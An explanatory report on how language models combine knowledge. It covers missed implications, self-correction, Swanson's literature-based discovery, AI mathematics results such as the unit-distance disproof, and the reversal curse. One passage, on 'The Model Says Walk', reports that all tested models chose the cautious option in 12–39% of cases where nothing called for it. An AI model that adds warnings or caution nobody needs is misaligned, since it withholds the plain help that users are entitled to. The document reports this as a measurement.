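# Breadth and depth in language-model reasoning: missed implications, self-correction and fair comparison with people

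## How a language model produces an answer, and what breadth and depth mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give such a model the user's question and return its continuation as the answer. Developers train these models on a huge amount of human writing, so a single answer can draw correctly on medicine, law, history and cooking. The same answer can miss something that follows directly from two facts it contains, and still contain that mistake when it reaches the user. An answer's breadth is how many bodies of fact it draws on, and its depth is how far it works out what those facts imply. An answer can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

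### Tokens, layers and forward passes

CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University, describes the model's basic job as calculating what is most likely to come next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which reworks each token's numbers separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) documents a Chinese model with two versions. The smaller has 43 layers. The larger has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which it uses 49 billion for any one token.

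One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. It yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token. Then the process repeats. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare it to completing a film script from which someone has torn off the AI assistant's reply: a machine predicts the next word, the word goes on the end of the script, and the longer script goes back into the machine. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product of single predictions:

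$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\cdot P(b\mid a)\cdot P(c\mid a,b)$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the tokens of a three-token text, and the upright bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of $c$ when $a$ and $b$ come before it. Each further token adds a factor. A 600-token answer therefore takes 600 forward passes. Each pass has the user's entire question as input, so a date in the question is available at every step.

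Raschka explains in *Next token prediction* that the complete text is already known during training, so one forward pass can score the model's prediction at every position by the probability it gave to the correct next token. When the model answers a user, there is no correct continuation to score against, and the model has only the question and its own text so far to build on.

A left-to-right model cannot revise a token without generating the sequence again, as *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) points out. It may append a correction later, but the wrong sentence stays in the text. Diffusion language models are the exception. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), they start from a full-length draft of blanks and refine every position in parallel over a few rounds, though the plainest versions never blank out a token again after filling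 it in, so they never learn to revise. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still calls the left-to-right method dominant.

### Reasoning written out before the answer

A forward pass has a set number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. A model can work around this limit by doing the first step, writing down the intermediate result, and using it as input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem. Researchers call these notes a chain of thought, or written reasoning. The model generates them token by token, like any other text, so a thousand tokens of notes give it a thousand more forward passes before the answer begins.

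A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude models use their reasoning to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail.

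Developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 cannot switch this reasoning off, but the model may still answer without it. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains that the model decides on each request whether to reason first and for how long, and that at low effort settings it skips reasoning for simple tasks. Because many requests are harder than they look, the model may skip reasoning on some that need it.

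### Two kinds of single-pass answering

"Single pass" can mean either of two restrictions, and it matters which.

In one case, the model writes no reasoning before the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) enforces this on three fairly small models by capping the output so tightly that there is no room for intermediate steps. The cap works for multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Programming tasks needed a limit of 256 tokens, because a function does not fit into a handful, so the models could still write some reasoning there.

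The other restriction is that nobody revises the answer afterwards. The model may reason for as long as it likes beforehand, but the text goes out as first written. Anthropic's documentation runs the two together when it describes a single-pass answer as one with "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". They do come apart in practice. A model with its reasoning switched off can still receive its own answer back with a request to improve it, and a reasoning model that replies once has had scratch work but no second look at the finished text. (Written reasoning can include a trial draft and criticism of that draft, so the restriction on revision bites less hard on a reasoning model.)

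A person writing an essay normally works under neither restriction. She can make notes before she starts and change the opening after she has written the end. A comparison between a chatbot's immediate reply and her finished essay therefore reflects differences in working conditions as well as in ability.

### Breadth, depth and the missed implication

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his passport expires in four months and asks for a two-week itinerary in a country that admits only travellers whose passports have at least six months left on arrival. The reply is good in most respects. It picks regional dishes, explains the history of the sites, plans around the afternoon rains, and correctly states that he needs no visa for so short a stay. But it does not mention the passport rule, so an officer will turn him away at the border.

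Breadth is the number of separate fields or bodies of fact that an answer correctly draws on, and this one scores four: food, history, climate and visas. Depth is the number of inferences, each depending on the one before, that an answer correctly carries through. The chain that mattered here is short. Whenever he travels, his passport will have at most four months left; four months is less than six; so the officer will refuse him; so he has to renew the passport before he goes. The reply takes none of these steps. (A related term is the hop, one step from a fact to the next in a chain, as from a song to its singer to the singer's spouse.)

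A model misses an implication when its answer leaves out or contradicts a relevant consequence of facts the model has or can state when asked. This is much narrower than a "reasoning failure", which *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines as any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. A wrong date for a battle would be a reasoning failure under that definition, but not a missed implication.

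Papers define breadth and depth differently, so figures for "breadth" from different papers rarely measure the same thing. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the sense used here. It defines knowledge width as the size of the set of facts a question requires, and reasoning depth as the number of operations on that set. *Think 360°* (2026) uses width to mean exploring competing hypotheses, with backtracking. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) defines breadth as the ability to associate many clues at once, and *Physics of Language Models* (2025) uses "mental" depth only for chains of lookups that a model completes without writing anything down.

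### Three explanations for the missing warning

The itinerary doesn't show why the warning is missing. The model may never have recalled the six-month rule, it may have recalled the rule but failed to combine it with the expiry date, or it may have written something false about the passport and not corrected it. These faults occur at different steps, and each needs a different test.

When a model plans a trip but misses a passport rule, it may lack the fact or have failed to recall it. Asking it in a new conversation how long a passport must remain valid for entry to that country helps tell which. A wrong answer suggests that it probably lacks the fact, while a correct one shows that it had the fact but did not recall it when planning the trip. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as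 stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which gave the usual answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Because one wrong answer out of four was enough to count against a fact, the share they could not recall at all must be smaller. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single words, which can be available, meaning that a small hint brings them out, without being accessible on demand.

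Another way to tell the cases apart is to sample many answers. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies a failure as one of execution if at least one sampled continuation succeeds, and one of knowledge if none does. By that test, the model had the knowledge it needed if even one of many sampled itineraries includes the warning. The result depends on the number of samples.

The model might also recall the rule but fail to apply it. For example, the reply could list the rule as a general tip under "visas" and then plan the first day without taking it into account. One can test for this by adding the rule to the request and checking whether the itinerary changes. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) runs a similar test on an assistant whose user has mentioned a pollen allergy, and which suggests a picnic in an open field. The experiment gives the model the part of the conversation that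 mentions the allergy and, separately, states the preference outright. If the model ignores the preference even when it is stated outright, the failure is in applying the information rather than in retrieving or understanding it.

There is good evidence that models leave known facts unused. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that contain an impossibility, along with numbers that make it easy to start calculating and miss it. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The team kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so this figure does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. For four models, the team then returned to replies in which the model had recognised the obstacle but gone ahead anyway. When asked about the relevant fact separately from the task, the models answered correctly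 in over 90% of those cases. This is a strong case that the models knew the fact but did not use it in the replies that were retested. It does not explain the replies that never mentioned the obstacle.

A model can also use a fact wrongly. It might reason that the passport expires in four months, the trip lasts two weeks, and the passport will therefore be valid throughout. It has used the expiry date but compared it with the wrong requirement. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that when models correctly used all the supplied information about a programming interface, the program failed nearly half the time. Many studies cannot distinguish using a fact wrongly from not using it at all. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), models averaged 0.918 on questions that checked for the relevant clinical knowledge and 0.25 on the tasks that needed it. This rules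 out ignorance as the main cause, but it does not show which of these two failures was responsible.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes directly, using multiple-choice questions that depend on a complete list, such as the 88 official constellations. Their open-weight models averaged 31.9% correct. Supplying the full list raised that to 33.9%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 34.1%. Doing both raised it to 46.8%, so the missing facts and missing steps compounded each other. The team also read 100 errors that a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, made while reasoning step by step. They attributed 42 to incomplete knowledge, 38 to misapplied knowledge and 17 to a failure to see what the question required. The traveller's case could well be a failure of this last kind, because a request for an itinerary does not mention entry rules.

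The remaining explanation is that the model fails to correct a mistake after making it. Suppose the reply opens with "your passport covers the whole trip" and states the six-month rule near the end, when the model can no longer change the opening. One of the other explanations must still account for the false sentence, and this one adds a second failure. To test it, one can return the finished itinerary to the model and ask for errors. If the model finds the contradiction, it was able to detect it but had no occasion to while answering. If it doesn't, it may still do better when the same itinerary is presented as someone else's, since models can overlook errors in their own text. Revision that relies only on the model's judgement is called intrinsic self-correction; looking up the country's official entry requirements would be an outside check.

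Had the reply carried a warning, that would not have settled much either. A model that tells every traveller to renew his passport would get this case right without comparing any dates. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore score pairs of questions, one where a hidden constraint applies and one where a small edit removes it. For the traveller, the second version would give him a passport with three years to run. Their measure, selectivity, is

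$$S=p_A-p_R$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the cautious choice when the constraint applies and $p_R$ the probability of the same choice when it does not. A model that always warns has $S=0$. All ten models they tested made the cautious choice too often, in 12–39% of trials where nothing called for it, against 10% for the human raters. Where a constraint did apply, they mostly respected it: apart from cases like the car wash, where an object has to be present, the average for each type of constraint was between 92% and 100%, and violated preconditions like the passport rule are among those types. But each of those questions put two options side by side and asked for a choice between them. Someone who asks for an itinerary has not asked whether he can go.

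## Drawing on many fields in one answer

The traveller who asked for an itinerary named no field of knowledge, but the reply drew on food, history, climate and visa rules. Attention lets the model combine the country, the two weeks and the word "itinerary" when it begins the answer, rather than look up each field in turn. Because the model has trained on many guidebooks and travel pages, it is then likely to write about regional dishes, historic sites and afternoon rain. The text it writes is added to the prompt and affects what comes next. After a heading like "Weather", the next tokens will probably concern the climate, and when that part ends, the model is likely to move on to whatever usually follows it in a travel guide.

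Language models list considerations well under these conditions because each one only has to be relevant to the question. Visa rules, for example, belong in an answer about foreign travel whatever else it contains. Finding the consideration that decides the matter is harder because it depends on how the considerations affect each other. The six-month rule is a routine detail for most travellers, and it decides this man's trip only in combination with his passport's expiry date. A model can list twelve correct considerations without working out which one is decisive.

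### Patel's question

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that language models had memorised nearly everything people have written down, yet hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He found this puzzling because he thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure.

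Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models were not yet quite skilled enough to put their knowledge together, but were close, particularly in biology, where discoveries depend on knowing a lot. He said he didn't really have an answer for why knowing so much more than any person had not already given them an advantage.

The question rests on the assumption that anyone who knows both facts will notice the connection. That is doubtful even for people, because there are so many connections to notice.

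### Counting the pairs

Each of $n$ facts can go with any of the other $n-1$, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten facts make 45 pairs, a thousand make 499,500, and a million make about 500 billion. Some connections need three facts at once, and the number of triples grows even faster. A thousand facts make about 166 million triples.

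A model can store a million facts without storing what each pair of them implies. Nobody has written about most of these pairs, and most are worthless. The boiling point of ethanol, for example, has no bearing on the date of a treaty. To find a good pair, a person or a system has to consider the two facts together and judge whether anything interesting follows.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) made this argument about scientific papers in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialties small enough that they can read the literature in their own. The number of papers can only grow about as fast as the number of people writing them, but the number of possible connections between papers grows much faster. Specialists are badly placed to see connections between their own specialty and others. MEDLINE, the medical database they used, then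 held 8 million records, which make 32 trillion pairs. Spending one second on each pair would take a reader about a million years.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had found the kind of connection Patel asked about. People with Raynaud's disease lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they get cold. Some researchers had reported that these patients' blood can be abnormally viscous. Others, working on diet, had reported that an ingredient of fish oil makes blood less viscous. In 1986, Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

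Sometimes one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, but nobody has published anything on A and C. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on blood changes and Raynaud's, and found no citations linking the two groups. He called such cases undiscovered public knowledge. There are only 25 × 34 = 850 pairs to check between the two groups, but the difficulty was in picking those groups out of everything in medicine.

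A chain like this doesn't prove its conclusion. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or have another effect that cancels the benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledged this; they aimed to find hypotheses worth testing. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cites a controlled trial of this hypothesis with 32 patients at Albany Medical College. The investigators concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but the result agreed with Swanson's prediction.

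By 1996 the pair had seven such cases. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine by eleven separate routes, and more than twelve research groups later reported evidence for the connection. In another, indirect links suggested that the drug indomethacin might make patients' thinking worse, although there was already some evidence that it protects against Alzheimer's disease.

Swanson and Smalheiser's software took two sets of article titles, removed about 5,000 common words and listed the words that remained in both sets. A person then read the titles and decided whether any shared word pointed to a real argument, a judgement that Swanson and Smalheiser thought took a high level of expertise in the subject. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) later replicated the fish-oil discovery with statistics on how often words occur in the records, but they already knew what they were looking for, which made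 their task much easier than Swanson's.

This weakens Patel's comparison with a person. The doctors and chemists whose work Swanson used were more than moderately intelligent, and they did not notice the connection. But most of them had presumably read only one of the two literatures, while a language model has trained on both.

### Replies to the puzzle

The economist Tyler Cowen's answer in 2023 was "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." This fits fairly well with the number of possible pairs, which runs to trillions. A chatbot works on the request it is given, and a request that mentions both fish oil and Raynaud's has already picked out one pair. Cowen was less sure when he returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, where he passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. Tens of millions of people had by then made serious use of chatbots,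 and one might expect some of them to have asked the right question by accident.

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke rejects some sceptics' claim that a program which predicts the next token can only return what was in its training text. He argues that people also make new ideas by recombining old ones, and suspects that models need surrounding software to feed them the right combinations. He also considered whether models lacked new ideas because they can't run experiments. He thought mathematics was the best evidence against this explanation, because models need no laboratory there and still had no interesting results when he wrote, though they have since produced some.

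Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, looks for the cause in what a model does between requests, which is nothing. Its parameters do not change as it works, so it learns nothing from yesterday's attempt. It also has no equivalent of the idle thinking in which people suddenly see that two unrelated things belong together. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, proposes a background process to fill the gap:

1. Software picks two stored pieces of text at random.
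2. A model looks for links between them that are not obvious.
3. A second model, acting as critic, scores each link for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The good ones go back into the store, where they can combine with other things.

The last step lets the process mostly ignore triples. If any two of three facts make something worth keeping, the process stores the result and can pair it with the third fact later. It would miss a triple in which no two facts are interesting together, but Gwern guesses that such triples are too rare to matter. The last step also keeps the process from running out of pairs, because every stored link adds new ones.

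The trouble is the low hit rate. Gwern's rough upper bound is that daydreaming would make each use of a model twenty times as expensive, and few people would pay that for an occasional insight. The critic may be a bigger problem than the bill. Let $p$ be the share of pairs worth having, $s$ the share of those that the critic accepts, and $f$ the share of worthless pairs that it accepts by mistake. The share of accepted links that are any good is then

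$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair in 100,000 is worth having, and that the critic accepts nine in ten of those and one in a hundred of the rest. Out of a million pairs, it accepts 9 good links and about 10,000 bad ones. For nine in ten of the accepted links to be good, it could wrongly accept only about one pair in a million. Gwern recognizes this danger and suggests that links might need some outside review before they go into the store. Gwern describes the proposal as a sketch of a possible answer.

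Finding a new medical treatment means searching everything in print, but checking the itinerary takes far less. If the request and the reply contain twelve facts between them, there are 66 pairs, and a model could check them all in a page of notes. The facts behind the missing passport warning were one of a few dozen pairs already in the conversation, or would have been if the model had recalled the rule. So the combinatorial argument is a good reply to Patel's question about discoveries, but it doesn't excuse the mistake in the itinerary. Models do often fail to combine even two facts that they have stored, but for different reasons.

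### "5 plausible answers"

In April 2026, Patel offered $20,000 in prizes for essays of up to 1,000 words on questions such as how the companies that build AI models will ever turn a profit. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he explains that he chose questions that models had not answered to his satisfaction. He writes that a model will "identify 5 plausible answers" but lacks the context and taste to pick out the crucial factor and work through what it implies.

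Five answers make only ten pairs, so the difficulty can't be the number of combinations to search. The model has to weigh the answers against each other and then follow one of them through many steps, which this report calls depth. Patel's complaint is weak evidence. He chose the questions because models did badly on them, much as Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed, and he used only his own taste as the standard. Still, the complaint clearly describes a failure that many users will recognise.

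Such an answer may omit the crucial factor, or include it among the five without singling it out. One could find out which by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether the crucial factor appears in any of its answers.

On the question about profits, for example, the factors include the cost of training each new model, how easily customers can switch to a competitor, and how soon free models catch up. A good answer would identify which of these drives the others, and so which one to watch. A hundred separate answers could cover all three factors without any of them identifying the one that drives the others.

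In that case the fault would not be in recall, and asking for more answers would not fix it. But somebody still has to decide which factor is crucial. A model that can't recognise the crucial factor when writing may be no better at recognising it when ranking its own answers, and using a single human judge brings back the problem of taste. A comparison would be more convincing if several readers judged the model's answers against human essays without knowing which was which.

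### Tao's contrast, March 2026

Mathematics offers better evidence because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the reader's taste. In March 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast theme of knowledge without discovery. He said that AI models "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth, human experts at least".

By breadth he mainly meant trying many problems with moderate competence, which is different from drawing on many fields in one answer. By depth he meant staying with one hard problem and building on partial progress. He compared the models to machines that can jump two metres. They either reach the top of a low wall or fall, and they cannot jump partway, hold on and continue from there. When a session ends, the model loses everything it worked out.

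Tao's evidence was the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them. Almost all of those fifty had attracted next to no published work, and the typical solution combined one obscure technique with another result from the literature, which is very close to what Swanson did with fish oil. But whenever someone ran a model systematically over the whole collection, it solved only 1–2% of the problems. At 1%, a run over 1,100 problems yields 11 solutions and 1,089 failures, and most people will hear only about the solutions. Tao added that AI had stopped producing solutions on its own.

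In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) describes how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People who had worked on the problem began by translating it into probability theory. ChatGPT didn't, but Tao observed that its solution implicitly linked the numbers to probability. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting". Like Patel, he was still puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge of mathematics and strong reasoning were not already making big discoveries. At that time, models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most.

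Tao had also said that proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. He expected people working with AI to get further on such problems than AI alone. His contrast describes the models of early 2026, and what happened in May was already hard to reconcile with it.

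### The unit-distance result

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A grid can give more if we choose a longer distance that occurs more often and shrink the grid until that distance is 1. For example, 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so every point well inside a grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, which makes about $8n$ pairs. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways as the grid grows, Erdős reached $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. The term $c/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

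On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For arbitrarily large $n$, some arrangements of $n$ points have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs of points exactly distance 1 apart, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Sawin (2026) then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that the exponent can be 1.014. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specially for mathematics, and the company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

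In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof with their comments. They start by treating a grid point $(a,b)$ as the number $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Two points are 1 apart when their difference is a number of absolute value 1. So one needs many such numbers, and a set of points that mostly lands on itself when shifted by any of them.

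Erdős kept to one number system and let in more primes as the grid grew. The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and moves through an endless sequence of larger number systems, which mathematicians call number fields. At stage $f$ the points lie in a space of $f$ complex dimensions, and the proof projects them onto one of these, which is an ordinary plane. The set has at most $A^f$ points. Twice the number of its unit-distance pairs is at least $B^f$, and therefore

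$$\frac{\log(2\times\text{pairs})}{\log(\text{points})}\;\ge\;\frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

If $A$ and $B$ stay fixed while $f$ grows, and $B$ is larger than $A$, the right-hand side is a constant above 1. Proving the theorem then only requires showing that such number fields exist.

Two older pieces of number theory do that. The first, due to Golod and Shafarevich, supplies infinite towers of number fields that do not become more distorted as they grow, which keeps $A$ and $B$ under control. The second is a pigeonhole argument similar to one Ellenberg and Venkatesh used. The shortened proof forms $(k+1)^f$ combinations of prime factors and sorts them into $h$ classes, so at least one class holds at least $(k+1)^f/h$ of them. The ratios between combinations in that class lead to the numbers of absolute value 1. Choosing $k$ large enough makes $B$ exceed $A$.

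### Did the proof join distant fields?

The answer used algebraic number theory to settle a question in discrete geometry, and OpenAI describes these fields as very different parts of mathematics. Most people who had worked on the problem would not have known the theory of infinite towers. The answer therefore scores well on the measure of breadth used here.

The fields involved were closer than they may sound, however. Erdős's own grid already involves number theory if one treats its points as numbers $a+bi$. Others had used the same towers to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the Erdős problems, calls the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of the original one. He thinks people missed it because a good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things at once: spend serious time on the problem,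 try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect something from other number fields, and know the relevant theory well enough to see that it would work.

Will Sawin of Princeton explains why the third was so unlikely. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives essentially the same bound, so the choice of system doesn't seem to matter and there is no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but found this a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. In this case, good judgement about which approaches to abandon was part of the obstacle. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, reports that it tried a great many ideas from a wide range of mathematics and spent most of its effort trying to find a counterexample.

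Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample if they had been brought together to look for one and had spent as long on it. Nobody can check that now. Her explanation for why no one gathered them is again combinatorial, since without the model's proof there was no particular reason to put those people on that problem.

The connection has also led to further work. Eleven days after the announcement, *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explained it alongside a counterexample to another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

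### How deep was it?

The proof is deep in the sense that it relies on a long chain of dependent inferences. The lower bound on pairs depends on the supply of numbers of absolute value 1, which depends on the primes behaving in a certain way throughout the tower, which depends on the tower being infinite. An error at any of these points would have invalidated the proof. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and Bloom says it was completely valid, although people later simplified and improved it a good deal. Shankar noticed that once the model reached the crucial idea, it worked towards the proof quite methodically. That is hard to reconcile with Tao's description of models as jumping machines, at least within a single session.

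The complete argument still fits into a few pages, for a reader with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, proposes a different measure. Imagine giving an expert hints until she can reconstruct the proof. If the shortest sufficient hints take $k$ bits and she then needs time $t$, the difficulty is about

$$2^k+t$$

because without any hints she could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For the unit-distance problem Gowers would start with "look for a counterexample" and then suggest generalising Erdős's grid. A further hint, from Sawin, is to use number fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. More hints might be necessary, but Gowers thinks the total is fairly short. He guesses that the proof by Guth and Katz of a related Erdős conjecture, about how many different distances $n$ points must have, would take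 a much longer sequence because it involved several surprising ideas.

He says he is speculating, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Even so, the measure separates two things that Tao's word "depth" combines, the length of a chain of inferences and the number of new ideas it requires. The model carried a long chain through correctly but needed rather few new ideas to do it. One success is also little evidence of reliability, and Wood notes that the paper leaves out all the times when AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

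### Wide knowledge and many attempts

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Days later, Gowers (2026) pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous results from language models were examples or counterexamples, including the unit-distance result. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) similarly sorts the results into counterexamples and results obtained with existing techniques that the experts on a problem did not know or had not thought of using.

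Gowers doubts that models have a special gift for counterexamples, since they also prove difficult general statements. He thinks some ways of looking for an example suit their clear strengths, which are very wide knowledge and the speed to make many attempts that a person would judge unlikely to succeed. They can test every standard example in turn, or pick one at random and show that it probably works. Other methods depend on judging whether one is making progress. A mathematician may guess, diagnose why the guess fails and guess again, or may leave an object unspecified and determine it gradually as the proof requires.

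Gowers uses the word "nose" for the ability to tell a promising path from a hopeless one. This ability quickly becomes more valuable as the search gets longer. With ten options at each of twelve steps, there are $10^{12}$ paths, but someone who can reliably discard eight of the ten options at each step has only $2^{12}=4096$ left. Speed can make up for a poor nose only when the search is short.

His evidence that models lack this skill comes from his own conversations with ChatGPT. It often proposed approaches that looked promising until he thought about them. At other times it reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which was encouraging until it had happened five times with no visible progress. He offers two reasons why training might not supply the skill. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so models train on few examples of good and bad directions. Also,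 a system that can try nearly everything has little need to learn what to skip.

This is one mathematician's impression of one product, and Gowers expects it to become outdated, because he thinks models may have as good a nose as people within a year or two. He had also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they are so fast that they would already have produced a great many results. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in a day, but that number doesn't show how the results came about. A model could have found even a startlingly original argument in some paper and reused it, so Gowers suggests experimenting with weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying.

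## Why stored facts do not yield their consequences

Language models have often given wrong answers to questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" when they had to answer immediately, even when they could correctly answer a separate question about each fact. The huge number of possible pairs of facts can't explain these errors, because the question specifies which two to combine. Much of the explanation lies in how training stores a fact.

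### What training stores

Suppose the training text says that Russ is married to Hay. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise

$$P(\text{Hay}\mid\text{Russ is married to})$$

and does the same for any paraphrases. If another document says that Hay was born in a town called Showing, training separately raises the probability of "Showing" after "Hay was born in".

It follows that Hay is married to Russ, and that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. But neither sentence directly trains the model to predict "Russ" after "Hay is married to", or "Showing" after "Russ's spouse was born in". A database would store the marriage as a row with two columns, and a query could search either one. A language model instead has parameters that turn certain cues into certain continuations, and ordinary next-token training includes no step that works out what a sentence implies.

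The model may still get the consequences right, either because another document states them or because its layers combine the two facts during a forward pass. Researchers have reversed facts, edited them and chained them together to measure how often this happens.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

A language model trained on "A is B" often cannot supply A when asked about B, a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. They trained models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the models then could not name the work's composer. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions that named the parent and asked for the child, presumably because far more web pages start with the celebrity than with the parent.

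A fair test of reversal must ask for a statement that follows from the learned fact. Swapping the two terms is not enough, since a whale is a mammal but a mammal need not be a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore writes the learned fact as $A\,R\,B$ and the reversed one as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the relation $R$. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of".

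*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models fail at reversal because their training data presents the fact in only one order, not because they fail to learn that "child of" is the inverse of "mother of". When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical. The paper also points to evidence that diffusion models, which do not generate text from left to right, are less prone to the reversal curse.

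Berglund's team noted that models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is with stored facts. A model that learned entry rules from pages about individual countries might tell the traveller with the expiring passport about the six-month rule when he names the country, but omit that country when he asks which ones have such a rule.

### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing means altering a trained model's parameters to change one fact without retraining the whole model. For example, an edit might change the model's stored facts so that the musician Prince has a new sibling. If the model's facts stayed consistent with one another, every fact that depends on who Prince's sibling is would change too.

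RippleEdits, a benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether it does. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates several of its questions with this example. The profession of Prince's sibling should become the new sibling's profession. The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change as well, because Prince founded the label, and so should the answer to a question that uses Prince's full name. His mother should stay the same. (That last one is debatable, since siblings usually share a mother.)

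*SUIT* (2025) introduced an editing method of that name and compared it with two others on 100 edits of well-known people and things:

| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject under another name | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Another fact about the new object (the new sibling's profession) | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
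| The edited fact reached through another subject (the label's founder) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

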